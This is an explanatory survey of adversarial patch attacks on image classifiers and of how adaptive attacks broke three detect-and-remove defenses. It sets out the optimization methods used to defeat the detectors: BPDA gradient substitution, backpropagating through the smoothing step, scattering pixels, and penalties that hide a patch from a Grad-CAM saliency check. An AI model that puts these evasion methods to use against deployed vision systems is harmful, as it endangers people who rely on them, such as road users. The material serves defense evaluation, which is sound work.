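# Empirical defenses against adversarial patches and the adaptive attacks that broke them

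## What is an adversarial patch, and what is a fair test of a defense against it?

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image whose pixels an attacker sets freely to make a model give a wrong output. It can be a block of altered pixels in a digital file or a printed sticker in front of a camera. The usual target is an image classifier, a neural network that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, photographed a banana on a table, and a standard classifier, VGG16, labeled the photo "banana" with 97% confidence. When they placed a printed sticker on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence.

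Most earlier work on adversarial examples (inputs built to cause errors) spread faint changes over the whole image. A patch is plainly visible but covers only a few percent of the pixels. Starting in 2018, researchers proposed defenses that exploit this visibility and small size. Most are detect-and-remove defenses, which locate a suspected patch and then mask, smooth or repaint it, or reject the image. How well such a defense appears to work depends heavily on who attacks it and what the attacker knows.

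### How an attacker makes a patch

Brown and colleagues wanted a universal patch, one that an attacker optimizes once and can then use on many different images. Their objective is to make the following average as large as possible:

$$J(p) = \underset{x,\,l,\,t}{\mathbb{E}}\; \log P\big(y_{\text{target}} \mid A(x, p, t, l)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the patch, $y_{\text{target}}$ is the label the attacker wants, $x$ is a training image, $t$ is a rotation or rescaling, and $l$ is a position. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over random draws of $x$, $t$ and $l$. The operator $A$ transforms the patch and pastes it onto the image at position $l$. At each step the attacker draws a random image, transformation and position, computes the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the patch's pixels, and moves the pixels slightly in that direction, which raises the log-probability fastest. The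 network's weights stay fixed. Because the objective averages over many backgrounds and placements, a patch that works only in one corner of one photograph scores badly.

This generality requires a larger patch. Hayes reproduced the attack in *On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking* and reports that a patch covering 10% of the picture succeeded on over 90% of images.

A patch can be much smaller if it only has to work on one image, in one position. *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018), short for "localized and visible adversarial noise", fits such a patch by raising the network's score for the target label while lowering its score for the label currently on top. The patch was a square of 42 by 42 pixels in an image of 299 by 299, about 2% of the area, near a corner and away from the main object. In 79% of roughly a hundred trials, the network gave the target label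 with at least 90% confidence. The top label was the target in 91% of trials and was wrong in 98%.

Karmon and colleagues obtained those three figures with noise values outside the range that a real pixel can take, so no image file or printed sticker could carry such noise. Two per cent is still a realistic patch size. In *Local Gradients Smoothing*, Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018) ran the LaVAN attack on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, with noise that they say could take any value within the valid range. A 2% patch cut an undefended network's accuracy from 75.61% to 11.00%, and a 4% patch cut it to 0.78%.

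The noise is also fragile. When Karmon and colleagues shifted it by one pixel, the network returned to the original label with high confidence. In a second setup, they drew a new image and position at every step, much as Brown and colleagues had done. This produced patches that an attacker can move around. With valid pixel values, these patches made the network rank the target label first in 74.1% of trials on unseen images, but with 90% confidence in only 28.3% of trials.

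All these numbers describe the classifiers and attacks of 2017 and 2018. Attackers have since targeted other kinds of model. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) presents *HardPatch*, an attack on models that take both images and text. Its universal version still needs more patches and queries than the version fitted to one image, because different images are sensitive in different places.

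### The threat model, and why it invites detection

A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, give the usual one for patches in exact form. The attacker picks one region of limited size, normally a square, and may give its pixels any valid values, but cannot touch a pixel outside it. The accuracy that a defense really achieves against this attacker is

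$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim X}\; \min_{p \in P,\; l \in L}\; \mathbf{1}\left[f(A(x, p, l)) = y\right]$$

where $X$ is the distribution that the images come from, $f$ the defended classifier, $y$ the correct label, $P$ the set of allowed patches and $L$ the set of allowed positions. The bracket equals 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. The minimum makes this a harsh standard: an image counts only if the classifier labels it correctly under every allowed patch in every allowed position. Restricting the patch to a square gives away less than it seems to, since an attacker can leave some of the square's pixels alone. Any other shape that fits inside the square therefore falls under the same model.

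The attacker here is white-box, meaning they know the model's weights and can compute its gradients. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) add in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that the attacker should also know the defense. They base this on Kerckhoffs' principle in cryptography, which holds that a system must stay secure even when everything except the key is public. They allow the defender to keep a secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each image meet these conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtraction.

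Under these rules, a patch covering 2% of the pixels must outweigh an object that may fill half the frame, so it tends to be strong, compact and unlike its surroundings. Naseer and colleagues observed that the attacks of the time concentrated sharp, high-frequency changes in one spot, so their defense, Local Gradients Smoothing, damps the regions where neighboring pixels differ most. Hayes's defense, Digital Watermarking, uses a saliency map, which estimates how much each part of an image influences the model's output. The influential pixels are scattered in an ordinary photograph, but a patch produces a dense cluster of them, which the defense finds and masks.

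The threat model doesn't require a patch to look like this, however. Brown and colleagues supposed that their patch works by being far more salient to the network than any real object. Karmon and colleagues tested that idea by computing which pixels would have to change for the network to recover the right label. Much of the correction fell outside the patch, and for some images nearly all of it did. In *IAP*, Dutta and Zhang (2025) built patches that blend into the picture. They place each patch where the classifier is sensitive and the texture is busy enough to hide changes, and they penalize changes that a human eye would notice. The patches still produce a label of the attacker's choice, and they got past several defenses that rely on high saliency. The telltale signs come from particular optimization methods, and an attacker who knows which sign a detector measures can add a penalty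 for it.

### Static and adaptive attacks

Most experiments on patch defenses use some version of an iterative gradient attack introduced in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016). Later papers call it the iterative fast gradient sign method (IFGSM). The attack computes the gradient of the classifier's error with respect to the pixels, changes each pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that increases the error, clips the result to the allowed range, and repeats. For a patch, the attack changes only the pixels inside the patch region, and those pixels can take any valid value.

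The model that supplies the gradient matters more than the algorithm. In a static attack, the attacker builds the patch against the undefended model and then tests it on the defended one. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the patch with knowledge of the defense, usually by optimizing through it, so that each step accounts for whatever the defense will mask or smooth.

The difference between static and adaptive tests can be very large. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a universal patch that succeeded in 94.33% of cases against undefended infrared vision-language models. Retraining the model on images containing the patch cut that patch's success rate to 15.33%, but a new patch optimized against the retrained model succeeded in 78.00% of cases. The static result alone would make the defense look close to a solution. *A Single Set of Adversarial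 Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) reports a similar gap for systems that locate people in images. A detector with a defense named FNC kept an average precision (a standard detection score) above 60% against static patches as they grew to one and a half times their usual size. Against adaptive patches of that largest size, it did no better than an undefended detector.

Carlini and colleagues conclude that a test against non-adaptive attacks is "of very limited utility", but *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) reports both adaptive and non-adaptive tests, and calls the attacker who does not know the defense weaker but more realistic. This view has some merit, because a finished patch can, as Brown and colleagues pointed out, circulate on the internet for anyone to print, and most people who print one will know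 nothing about the system they point it at. But an adaptive patch can spread the same way, and it takes only one capable person to make it. A non-adaptive test measures protection against existing patches, which is worth knowing but is not what authors usually mean when they call a defense robust.

### Defenses that only hide the gradient

An adaptive attack by gradient runs into trouble when the defense contains a step that has no useful derivative. Rounding is the simplest case. Suppose a defense $g$ rounds the brightness of each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the nearest tenth before the classifier receives it, and let $f$ be the classifier's error as a function of the rounded value. A pixel at 0.62 becomes 0.6. Nudge it to 0.63 and it still becomes 0.6, so the error does not move. The derivative of $g$ is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it does not exist, and the chain rule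 gives

$$\frac{d}{dx} f(g(x)) = f'(g(x)) \cdot g'(x) = f'(0.6) \cdot 0 = 0$$

IFGSM then has no direction to follow and stays where it started. But a change that produces a wrong label may lie just past the next jump, at 0.65.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes the standard way around this, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the defense unchanged in the forward pass, but replaces it with a smooth stand-in when computing gradients. Since rounding returns roughly what it receives, the stand-in can be the identity function, whose derivative is one. The gradient becomes $f'(0.6) \cdot 1$. If that is positive, steps of 0.02 take the pixel from 0.62 to 0.64 and then to 0.66, which rounds to 0.7 and so changes the classifier's input. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more of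 them. The stand-in should be used only in the backward pass, because the attack became much weaker or failed when Athalye and colleagues used it in both passes.

Athalye and colleagues broke JPEG compression this way, as well as a rounding defense that reduces the number of brightness levels in an image. Other defenses need a different stand-in. For one that encodes each pixel as a string of zeros and ones, they replaced the hard steps with ramps. The model's accuracy was 50% under the attack that the defense's designers had devised, and zero under BPDA with the same limit on the size of the changes.

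These attacks made faint changes to the whole image instead of adding a patch, but the warning also applies to any defense that processes the image first. Of nine defenses accepted at one leading conference in 2018, seven owed their apparent strength to what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. BPDA and two related techniques defeated six of these completely and one in part. The defenses had only made harmful inputs harder to find by following a gradient. An evaluation is flawed if an attack without access to gradients beats one with access, if a single large step beats many small ones, or if the attack still fails on some images when the attacker may change them without limit.

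Testing a defense with an adaptive attack is not enough either. By 2020 nearly all new defenses were published with such a test, but *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) still broke all thirteen that it examined, using no new techniques. The original evaluations had often reused an attack that worked on an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that this adaptation cannot be automated.

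### Measured accuracy and proved accuracy

Papers on patch defenses report up to three numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked images that the defended model classifies correctly, and it shows how much the defense lowers accuracy when there is no attack. Empirical robust accuracy is the share of images still classified correctly under a particular attack. Certified accuracy is the share for which a proof shows that no patch within the threat model can change the model's correct prediction.

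Empirical robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. The definition above takes a minimum over every patch and position, which is infeasible to compute exactly, so an attack tries only some of them. If it finds no patch that works, the image counts as safe, although a better attack might have succeeded. Chiang and colleagues warn that the measured figure can be far too high. Certified accuracy, by contrast, is a lower bound. Methods such as interval bound propagation, which tracks the range of values each part of a network could take under any allowed patch, overestimate what the attacker can do, so they fail to certify some images that are in fact safe.

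*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports both bounds. Its system classifies German road signs under a square patch that covers 2.4% of the image. On 2,000 test images, certified accuracy was 60.0% and measured accuracy under attack was 85.7%. The true robust accuracy on those images lies between the two, and because the attack was static, a stronger one could well lower the upper bound. The same defense with a normally trained network had a measured accuracy of 74.6%, which makes the two systems look fairly close, but a certified accuracy of only 4.8%.

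As Carlini and colleagues note, a certificate covers only the particular images that someone has checked. It also holds only within its threat model. *CertMask* (2025), a recent certified defense, allows patches with any content at any position, but its ImageNet evaluation tests only square patches of up to 3% of the pixels. The universal patch of 2017, at 10%, would fall outside that range.

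## How do watermark removal and gradient smoothing erase a patch, and how were they broken?

Digital Watermarking and Local Gradients Smoothing, both from 2018, were among the first defenses against patches. Both edit the image before it reaches the classifier, without changing the network's weights. Digital Watermarking looks for influential pixels, and Local Gradients Smoothing looks for sharp contrasts. The reported results were good for both, but in 2020 Chiang and colleagues cut the accuracy of each below 15% with patches covering 2% of the image.

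### Digital Watermarking

Hayes's *On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking* compares a patch to a watermark that an attacker has stamped on a photograph. The defense is based on inpainting, the restoration of damaged pictures. It finds the damaged area and covers it. The name is a little misleading, because the defense adds no watermark.

Hayes built two versions. The non-blind version receives the patch's location along with the image, so it only has to fill the hole. It uses a method by Alexandru Telea, which Hayes chose for its speed. The method starts at the edge of the hole and works inward. For each missing pixel $u$, it takes the known pixels $v$ in a small neighborhood $B(u)$ and computes

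$$I(u) = \frac{\sum_{v \in B(u)} w(u,v)\,\big[I(v) + \nabla I(v)\cdot(u-v)\big]}{\sum_{v \in B(u)} w(u,v)}$$

where $I$ is brightness, $\nabla I(v)$ is the rate at which brightness changes around $v$, and $w$ is a weight. Each known neighbor supplies a guess by extending its local trend to $u$, and the method averages the guesses.

On the classifier VGG-19, this restored the original label for 99.2% of images under a targeted LaVAN attack (one that aims at a particular wrong label) with a patch covering 2% of the image. It took about seven milliseconds per image. With a patch covering a quarter of the image, it restored the label for 68.5%, since there was much more to fill in. But these figures measure how well removal works when detection is perfect, and Naseer and colleagues object that a defender who already knows where the patch is has no problem left to solve.

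The blind version has to find the patch itself. It first uses guided backpropagation to make a saliency map for the label that the classifier currently predicts. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient of the label's score with respect to each pixel by working backward through the network. At the many units that pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero, it discards the signal if either the unit's original input or the signal coming back is negative.

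The defense then marks every pixel whose saliency exceeds a threshold. It grows the marked areas slightly and shrinks them again, which closes small holes, and it drops any connected area below a minimum size. Finally, it blacks out the areas that remain and gives the result to the classifier. (Hayes's pseudocode reverses the threshold, and a footnote swaps the usual definitions of dilation and erosion, the growing and shrinking steps. Anyone rebuilding the defense should follow the prose.)

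Hayes tested the blind version on 400 ImageNet images with VGG-19, first against static attacks. When targeted patches covered 2% of the image, it restored the original label in 93.5% to 98.0% of cases, depending on the attack and on how confident the attacker wanted the network to be. Recovery was less frequent with larger patches. For targeted LaVAN patches built to reach 90% confidence, it was 67.2% when they covered 10% of the image and 15.3% at 25%.

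The defense did much worse against untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong label, undoing only 63.0% of them at the 2% size. Hayes argues that an untargeted attack stops as soon as the label changes, so the finished patch has only just enough influence to change it and leaves a fainter trace in the saliency map. This is a problem for a defense that relies on saliency, because many attackers need only a wrong label.

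The defense also lowers accuracy on clean images. Hayes reports that it causes 12% of them to be misclassified, and VGG-19's accuracy on them fell from 74.2% to 65.4%. The two figures agree if the 12% refers only to images that the network classified correctly without the defense.

### Scattering the altered pixels

Hayes also attacked the blind version of the defense, assuming an attacker who knows how it works but not its thresholds. Hayes treats these thresholds like the key of a cipher, but the attacker can estimate them during the attack. Simply running LaVAN against the defended model fails because the patch often crosses the area threshold well before the network gives the target label. The defense then masks the patch, and the attacker gets no further information to optimize with.

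Hayes gets around this by breaking up the cluster. The attacker picks pixels at random within a permitted area, thins them out so that the growing step cannot merge them, and optimizes only those that remain. The altered pixels always made up 2% of the image, but Hayes varied the area over which they could spread. When that area was also 2%, making an ordinary dense patch, the defense restored the label in 98.0% of cases. Recovery fell to 91.2% with a permitted area of 5%, to 73.3% with 10%, to 29.9% with 25%, and to 4.6% when the pixels could lie anywhere.

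The last two figures come from noise spread over a quarter of the picture or all of it, which is no longer a small patch. Hayes acknowledges this but argues that someone who uploads a file to an online classifier controls every pixel and has no reason to confine the noise to one corner. That argument is fair for uploaded files, but it doesn't apply to stickers.

Scattering didn't gain the attacker much within a box of fixed size either. In a box covering 10% of the image, scattered pixels left recovery at 73.3%, while a patch that filled the box lowered it to 67.2%. At 25%, the figures were 29.9% and 15.3%. A full box hides more of the image even after the defense has masked it, so the comparison doesn't isolate evasion. The experiment also left open whether an attacker could design a compact patch to get past the defense, and Hayes concluded that the defense was sufficient against localized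 attacks "in their current form".

### Local Gradients Smoothing

The "gradients" in this defense's name are not the ones an attacker follows. They measure how quickly brightness changes from one pixel to the next, and they are large at edges and in noisy texture. Naseer and colleagues compute their size $\|\nabla x\|$ at every pixel of the image $x$ and rescale it to run from 0 to 1:

$$g(x) = \frac{\|\nabla x\| - \|\nabla x\|_{\min}}{\|\nabla x\|_{\max} - \|\nabla x\|_{\min}}$$

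The sharpest edge in the picture therefore gets the value 1. Next, the defense divides this map into overlapping windows of 15 by 15 pixels. If the average of $g$ in a window is above 0.1, the window keeps its values, and otherwise the defense sets them to zero. This spares the calmer parts of the picture. The defense then changes the image to

$$T(x) = x \odot (1 - \lambda g(x))$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel, $\lambda$ sets the strength, and the defense clips $\lambda g$ to the range from 0 to 1.

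At $\lambda = 2.3$, the strongest setting that Naseer and colleagues report, a pixel with $g = 0.2$ has $\lambda g = 0.46$ and keeps 54% of its brightness. A pixel with $g = 0.5$ has $\lambda g = 1.15$, which the defense clips to 1, so the pixel turns black, as does any pixel with $g$ above about 0.43. Despite its name, gradient smoothing darkens busy regions more than it smooths them.

Static LaVAN patches of 42 by 42 pixels cut the undefended Inception v3 network's accuracy on ImageNet to 11.0%. With the defense, accuracy was 70.9%, and it fell only to 69.4% with patches of 60 by 60 pixels, about 4% of the image. The defense modestly reduced accuracy on clean images, from 75.6% to 71.1%. A weaker setting, $\lambda = 1.5$, raised clean accuracy to 72.7% but reduced accuracy under the larger patch to 55.7%. Naseer and colleagues also tested 1,000 images that the network had misclassified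 as "toaster" because of a universal patch covering 10% of the picture. The defense restored the correct label on 90.5% of them, and Digital Watermarking did so on 80%.

In the LaVAN test, Digital Watermarking scored higher under attack with the small patch (67.7%) than on clean images (52.8%). This happens because the defense masks something in nearly every image. When a patch is present, it dominates the saliency map, so the defense removes it and leaves the object visible. On a clean photograph, the most influential region is usually the object itself, so the defense blacks out what the network needs to recognize. Chiang and colleagues noticed the same pattern in their own experiments.

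The 67.7% cannot be the defense's true robust accuracy, because robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, which was 52.8% here. The threat model lets the attacker choose any valid pixel values, including the original ones, so the attacker can always submit the clean image. The static patch raised accuracy by drawing the mask away from the object.

Besides static attacks, Naseer and colleagues tested several defenses against BPDA. They used 1,000 random images and a 42 by 42 patch, and kept the target label, patch position and number of steps the same for every defense. The attack succeeded on 88% of images with no defense, 73.3% with JPEG compression, 25.6% with Digital Watermarking and 18% with Local Gradients Smoothing. They attribute the last figure to the defense suppressing the noise almost to zero, which leaves little for BPDA to exploit.

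### Adaptive patches break both defenses

Chiang and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2020 with stronger attacks. They used contiguous square patches and placed them only in the corners of the image, so the attacker had less freedom than the threat model allows. Any wrong label counted as a success. They ran Digital Watermarking with VGG-19, as Hayes had, and Local Gradients Smoothing with Inception v3. Before adapting the attack, they checked that they could roughly reproduce the published results with static patches. Their figures for accuracy under attack on ImageNet were:

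| Defense | Attack | 42×42 | 52×52 | 60×60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Gradients Smoothing | Static | 78% | 75% | 71% |
| Local Gradients Smoothing | Adaptive | 14% | 5% | 3% |
| Digital Watermarking | Static | 56% | 49% | 45% |
| Digital Watermarking | Adaptive | 13% | 8% | 5% |

The attack on Digital Watermarking used BPDA with the identity function as the stand-in for the defense. As Hayes had described, small changes to a masked patch no longer alter the classifier's input, so the true gradient is zero. BPDA instead computes the gradient as if the masked pixels had passed through unchanged, which lets the attacker keep adjusting the patch until the mask misses it. The attack worked with a solid square in a corner and did not need to scatter the patch.

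For Local Gradients Smoothing, Chiang and colleagues computed the gradient through the smoothing step itself. Choosing windows and applying the threshold have no useful derivative, but they found that the smoothing formula supplies enough information without them. The formula shows what an attacker gains. For a pixel $i$ in a window above the threshold, with $\lambda g_i$ below 1,

$$\frac{\partial T_i}{\partial x_j} = \delta_{ij}\,(1 - \lambda g_i) \;-\; \lambda x_i\,\frac{\partial g_i}{\partial x_j}$$

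where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ are the same pixel and 0 otherwise. The first term accounts for the darkening that the pixel already suffers. The second describes how a change to pixel $j$ makes the darkening of pixel $i$ better or worse. The identity stand-in replaces the whole expression with $\delta_{ij}$, so it contains nothing about the second effect.

That omission can send the attack the wrong way. Take a pixel with brightness 0.5 and $g = 0.2$, and suppose a brighter pixel there would increase the classifier's error. The defense dims the pixel to 0.27 before it reaches the classifier. Following the identity gradient, the attacker raises the original brightness to 0.8. If the added contrast with neighboring pixels pushes $g$ up to 0.4, the defense keeps only 8% of the brightness, and the classifier receives a darker pixel than before, at 0.064. A gradient through the smoothing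 step includes this effect, so it can steer the patch toward patterns smooth enough to survive the defense.

Even this gradient disappears when the defense clips a pixel to black. Scheurer, Schmalfuss and colleagues ran into this problem in *Detection Defenses* (2023) when they extended the attack to optical flow, which estimates how things move between two video frames. They found that clipping caused most of the gradient loss, so they added a penalty on sharp differences inside the patch.

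Their results for one network, FlowNetC, resemble the ImageNet ones. They measured how far a patch shifted the motion estimates elsewhere in the frame. An ordinary patch produced an average error of 73.74 without a defense and 3.75 with Local Gradients Smoothing, but a patch designed to get past the defense raised the error to 23.36. The six other networks did worse with the defense than without it, even against ordinary patches, because the defense blackened useful detail all over the frame. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) also reports that a smoothness term in the attacker's objective makes this defense easier to bypass.

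### Why did the two adaptive tests disagree?

Naseer and colleagues' adaptive attack succeeded on only 18% of images, but a later adaptive attack by Chiang and colleagues reduced the same defense to 14% accuracy at the same patch size. Both results can be correct, because accuracy under one attack is only an upper bound on accuracy under the strongest possible attack. The later result shows that effective corner patches exist for most of the images tested, but it does not explain why the earlier attack missed them.

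The tests differed in at least two ways. Naseer and colleagues describe BPDA as ignoring the defense in the backward pass, which amounts to treating it as the identity function, while Chiang and colleagues backpropagated through the smoothing step. The earlier attack also succeeded only if the network gave one chosen label, while the later one counted any wrong label as a success.

The image sets or the scoring probably differed as well. Chiang and colleagues measured 78% for the defended network under static attack, higher than the 75.6% Naseer and colleagues measured for the same type of network with no attack or defense.

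The gradient can't explain why the two groups got such different results against Digital Watermarking, although the example of the darkened pixel shows how it could matter. Both groups attacked the defense with the identity stand-in, yet one reported only 25.6% attack success, while the other reduced accuracy to 13%. The attacker's goal may explain part of the gap, and the two groups also used different networks.

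The earlier test of Digital Watermarking is also hard to interpret. Naseer and colleagues write that they tested the defense "given the mask location", which suggests the non-blind version, but in the caption of their results table they call it the blind one. If the defense had painted over a known location, the patch could not have influenced the classifier, so a success rate of 25.6% would be surprising.

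Two later papers offer some evidence that the stand-in matters for Local Gradients Smoothing. Chen and Wei (2023), in *Defending Adversarial Patches via Joint Region Localizing and Inpainting*, ran two BPDA attacks on a traffic-sign classifier, with patches covering 5% of the image. With Digital Watermarking, the classifier kept 5.0% and 15.0% accuracy, hardly better than the undefended network's 4.4% and 8.8%. With Local Gradients Smoothing, it kept 77.4% and 68.5%.

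*DIFFender* (2023), which introduces a defense that repairs images with a generative model, reports the same ordering on ImageNet. It tested the defenses on 512 images that the undefended Inception v3 network had classified correctly. Under two BPDA attacks of 100 steps each, accuracy was 1.2% and 9.4% with Digital Watermarking, and 55.5% and 50.4% with Local Gradients Smoothing. A later version of the paper, *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (2024), gives the patch size as 5% of the image.

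Digital Watermarking collapsed under BPDA in three sets of experiments. Local Gradients Smoothing held up under BPDA in three, and failed badly on ImageNet only when the attacker backpropagated through the smoothing step. This pattern would be expected if the identity stand-in gives attackers a poor gradient for smoothing in particular. But the evidence is weaker than the number of experiments suggests. The two 2023 papers share an author, and neither specifies which stand-in it used for Local Gradients Smoothing. Both also tested the older defenses as rivals to a new one, so the researchers had little reason to strengthen the attack. None of these papers compares the two gradients on the same images with the same goal, so it is still unknown how much of the gap comes from the gradient.

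## Does SentiNet survive an attacker who knows how it works?

SentiNet (Chou, Tramèr and colleagues, 2018) uses saliency to find a suspicious region, as Digital Watermarking does, but then pastes that region onto other photographs. A universal patch has to work on many images, so it should change the labels of these photographs too, while an ordinary region such as a dog's face usually won't. SentiNet rejects the original image if the region behaves like a patch. It needs no retraining and no examples of attacks.

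### From a heatmap to a verdict

SentiNet first lists other classes that the image may contain. An algorithm called selective search splits the image into segments along its patterns and edges, the classifier labels each segment, and SentiNet keeps the most confident labels. In a shorter 2020 version of the paper, it keeps two labels, because an ImageNet image contains about 1.5 classes on average.

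The next step uses Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse saliency map from a late layer of the network. Such a layer produces a stack of feature maps $A^k$, each recording how strongly one learned feature appears at each location $(i,j)$. For a class $c$ with score $y^c$, Grad-CAM computes

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad G^c_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

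where $Z$ is the number of locations. The weight $\alpha_k^c$ measures how much the score rises, on average, when feature $k$ gets stronger. The heatmap $G^c$ is high where features that favor the class are present.

SentiNet computes this heatmap for the predicted class and keeps every location above 15% of the maximum. This mask often covers part of the real object as well as the patch, so SentiNet makes a mask for each of the other classes and subtracts it. If a patch sits beside a face, the mask for the person's true identity covers the face, and subtracting it leaves mostly the patch.

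SentiNet then pastes the remaining region onto 100 clean images and counts how many change to the suspect class. A large region can change labels just by covering objects, so SentiNet repeats the test with an inert pattern, such as random noise, in place of the region's content and records the classifier's average confidence. A small adversarial patch scores high on both measures because it changes many labels, while noise of the same shape leaves the classifier confident. A large harmless region may also change many labels, but noise of that shape hides the objects too, so confidence drops.

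Finally, SentiNet plots the two measures for clean images and fits a curve along the outer edge of the points. It flags a new image if its point lies outside the curve by more than a margin, which is based on the clean points that fall outside the curve. Chou and colleagues estimate that all this adds 2.5 seconds per image, of which selective search takes two.

### Results against ordinary patches

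Chou and colleagues pasted Brown and colleagues' "toaster" patch at random positions on 400 ImageNet images, covering about 25% of each. The patch fooled VGG-16 on 338 of them, and SentiNet detected 333 of those. SentiNet also wrongly flagged 4.8% of clean images. For a physical test, they filmed a banana with and without a printed patch beside it. SentiNet detected the patch in 93.7% of 541 frames and passed 90.2% of 610 clean frames. A majority vote over ten frames at a time would have been correct throughout both sets.

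These patches were static, and the digital ones had more than ten times the area of the 2% patches used against Digital Watermarking. In *Jujutsu*, Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman (2023) reimplemented SentiNet as a baseline for their own defense and tested it on ImageNet with universal patches covering 5% to 7% of the image. SentiNet detected 73.0% of them and wrongly flagged 7.7% of clean images.

Chen and colleagues blame the misses on the subtraction step, which can remove the patch if it also appears in another class's mask. The 2020 version of *SentiNet* guards against this by testing the original mask as well as the reduced ones. Chen and colleagues mention only the reduced masks when describing their rebuilt system, so the original design may do better than 73%.

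### The designers' own adaptive tests

Chou and colleagues also considered a white-box attacker who knows every component of SentiNet. The 2020 version of *SentiNet* says there are seven attacks but describes six. The researchers ran three of them, all against Grad-CAM, and addressed the others only by argument.

| Attack | Run or argued | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Recreate a chosen heatmap with noise over the whole image | Run | Worked, but the threat model allows only a small region |
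| Use noise in one place to move the heatmap to another | Run | Failed in the example shown |
| Reduce the heatmap over the patch | Run | Weakened the patch |
| Include an area that suggests another class, so that subtraction removes part of the patch | Argued | Judged very hard, perhaps infeasible |
| Make selective search return many tiny segments, so that the mask stays too large | Argued | Judged unlikely to work |
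| Train the network to respond to the inert pattern | Argued | Doesn't apply if the attacker cannot alter the network |

Chou and colleagues tested the third attack most thoroughly. Its objective rewarded both a wrong label and a small heatmap over the patch, with an adjustable weight on each. For each weighting, they made 40 universal patches and tried each patch on 100 images. The more weight they gave to a small heatmap, the less often the patches fooled the network. At the best balance, about 10% of attempts achieved both goals. They concluded that Grad-CAM captures something inherent in a working patch, so an attacker cannot hide the patch without weakening it.

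A patch counted as hidden if it overlapped the Grad-CAM region by less than half, and no result shows whether SentiNet's later steps would have caught it. The 10% is therefore not the rate at which patches got past SentiNet. SentiNet might still recognize a patch from a fragment, or miss one that lay mostly inside the mask.

Chou and colleagues concede that SentiNet struggles with large patches. As the patch region grows, the inert pattern covers more of the image and the attack looks more like a large, harmless object. When they made patches covering more than 35% of the image partly transparent, the patches fell below the detection curve and still succeeded 90% of the time.

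The 2020 version of *SentiNet* also limits its threat model to contiguous, universal patches. A patch fitted to one photograph, like those of LaVAN, may not change the label of another, so the pasting test can miss it. The threat model excludes scattered pixels like Hayes's too, although SentiNet did locate both of two separate compact patches in 97.4% of cases.

### Hiding a patch from Grad-CAM

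Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, pursued the same two goals with much more success. They chose the patch $z$ to minimize

$$\ell(\tilde{x};\,t) + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{patch}} \hat{G}^{t}_{ij}(\tilde{x})$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the image with the patch in place, $\ell$ is low when the network gives the target label $t$, and $\hat{G}^t$ is the Grad-CAM heatmap for that label, rescaled to add up to one. The sum is therefore the share of the heatmap's total energy that falls on the patch, and $\lambda$ sets how much hiding matters.

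They tested this on 50,000 ImageNet images, fitting a patch to each one and placing it in the top left corner, where it covered 8.2% of the area. Ordinary patches drew 76.3% of the heatmap's energy. Adding the penalty cut that share to 6.8%, below the 8.2% that an even heatmap would give. The hidden patches produced the target label on 77.9% of images, compared with nearly 100% for ordinary patches, though only 3.0% of images kept their original label. When any wrong label counted as success, the penalty cut the energy share from 50.9% to 2.6%, and fewer than one image in a thousand kept its label with either kind of patch.

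SentiNet is meant for universal patches, though, and Subramanya and colleagues tested those on a smaller problem. They made one patch for each of the 20 classes in PASCAL VOC, a standard image collection, and attacked a network trained with object outlines to make its Grad-CAM maps more accurate. With the penalty, no patch drew more than 3.7% of the energy. Nineteen of the twenty reached their target on more than 84% of test images, and the "cow" patch did so on 34.3%. Even without the penalty, the patches for "bus" and "potted plant" drew 0.0% and 1.1% of the energy and succeeded on 92.6% and 98.7% of images, so a universal patch evidently doesn't have to stand out in Grad-CAM.

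In another experiment, Subramanya and colleagues optimized a patch in the top left corner to raise the heatmap in the top right. The top right's share of the heatmap's energy rose from 1.7% to 7.6%, close to what it would hold if the energy were spread evenly, and the patch still caused the targeted misclassification on 83.5% of images. The increase is too small to create a convincing decoy, but it weakens the claim that a patch can affect the heatmap only where it sits.

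These results are hard to compare directly with the 10% that Chou and colleagues measured. Subramanya and colleagues optimized their universal patches for one fixed position and 20 classes, which is easier than making a patch that works anywhere on ImageNet. They also attacked only Grad-CAM, not the whole SentiNet pipeline. A patch with a small share of the heatmap's energy can still fall inside SentiNet's mask. In a perfectly even heatmap, every location exceeds 15% of the maximum, so the mask would cover the entire picture, including the patch. The inert pattern would then completely cover every test image too, which might well cause SentiNet to miss the attack, but neither group tested this.

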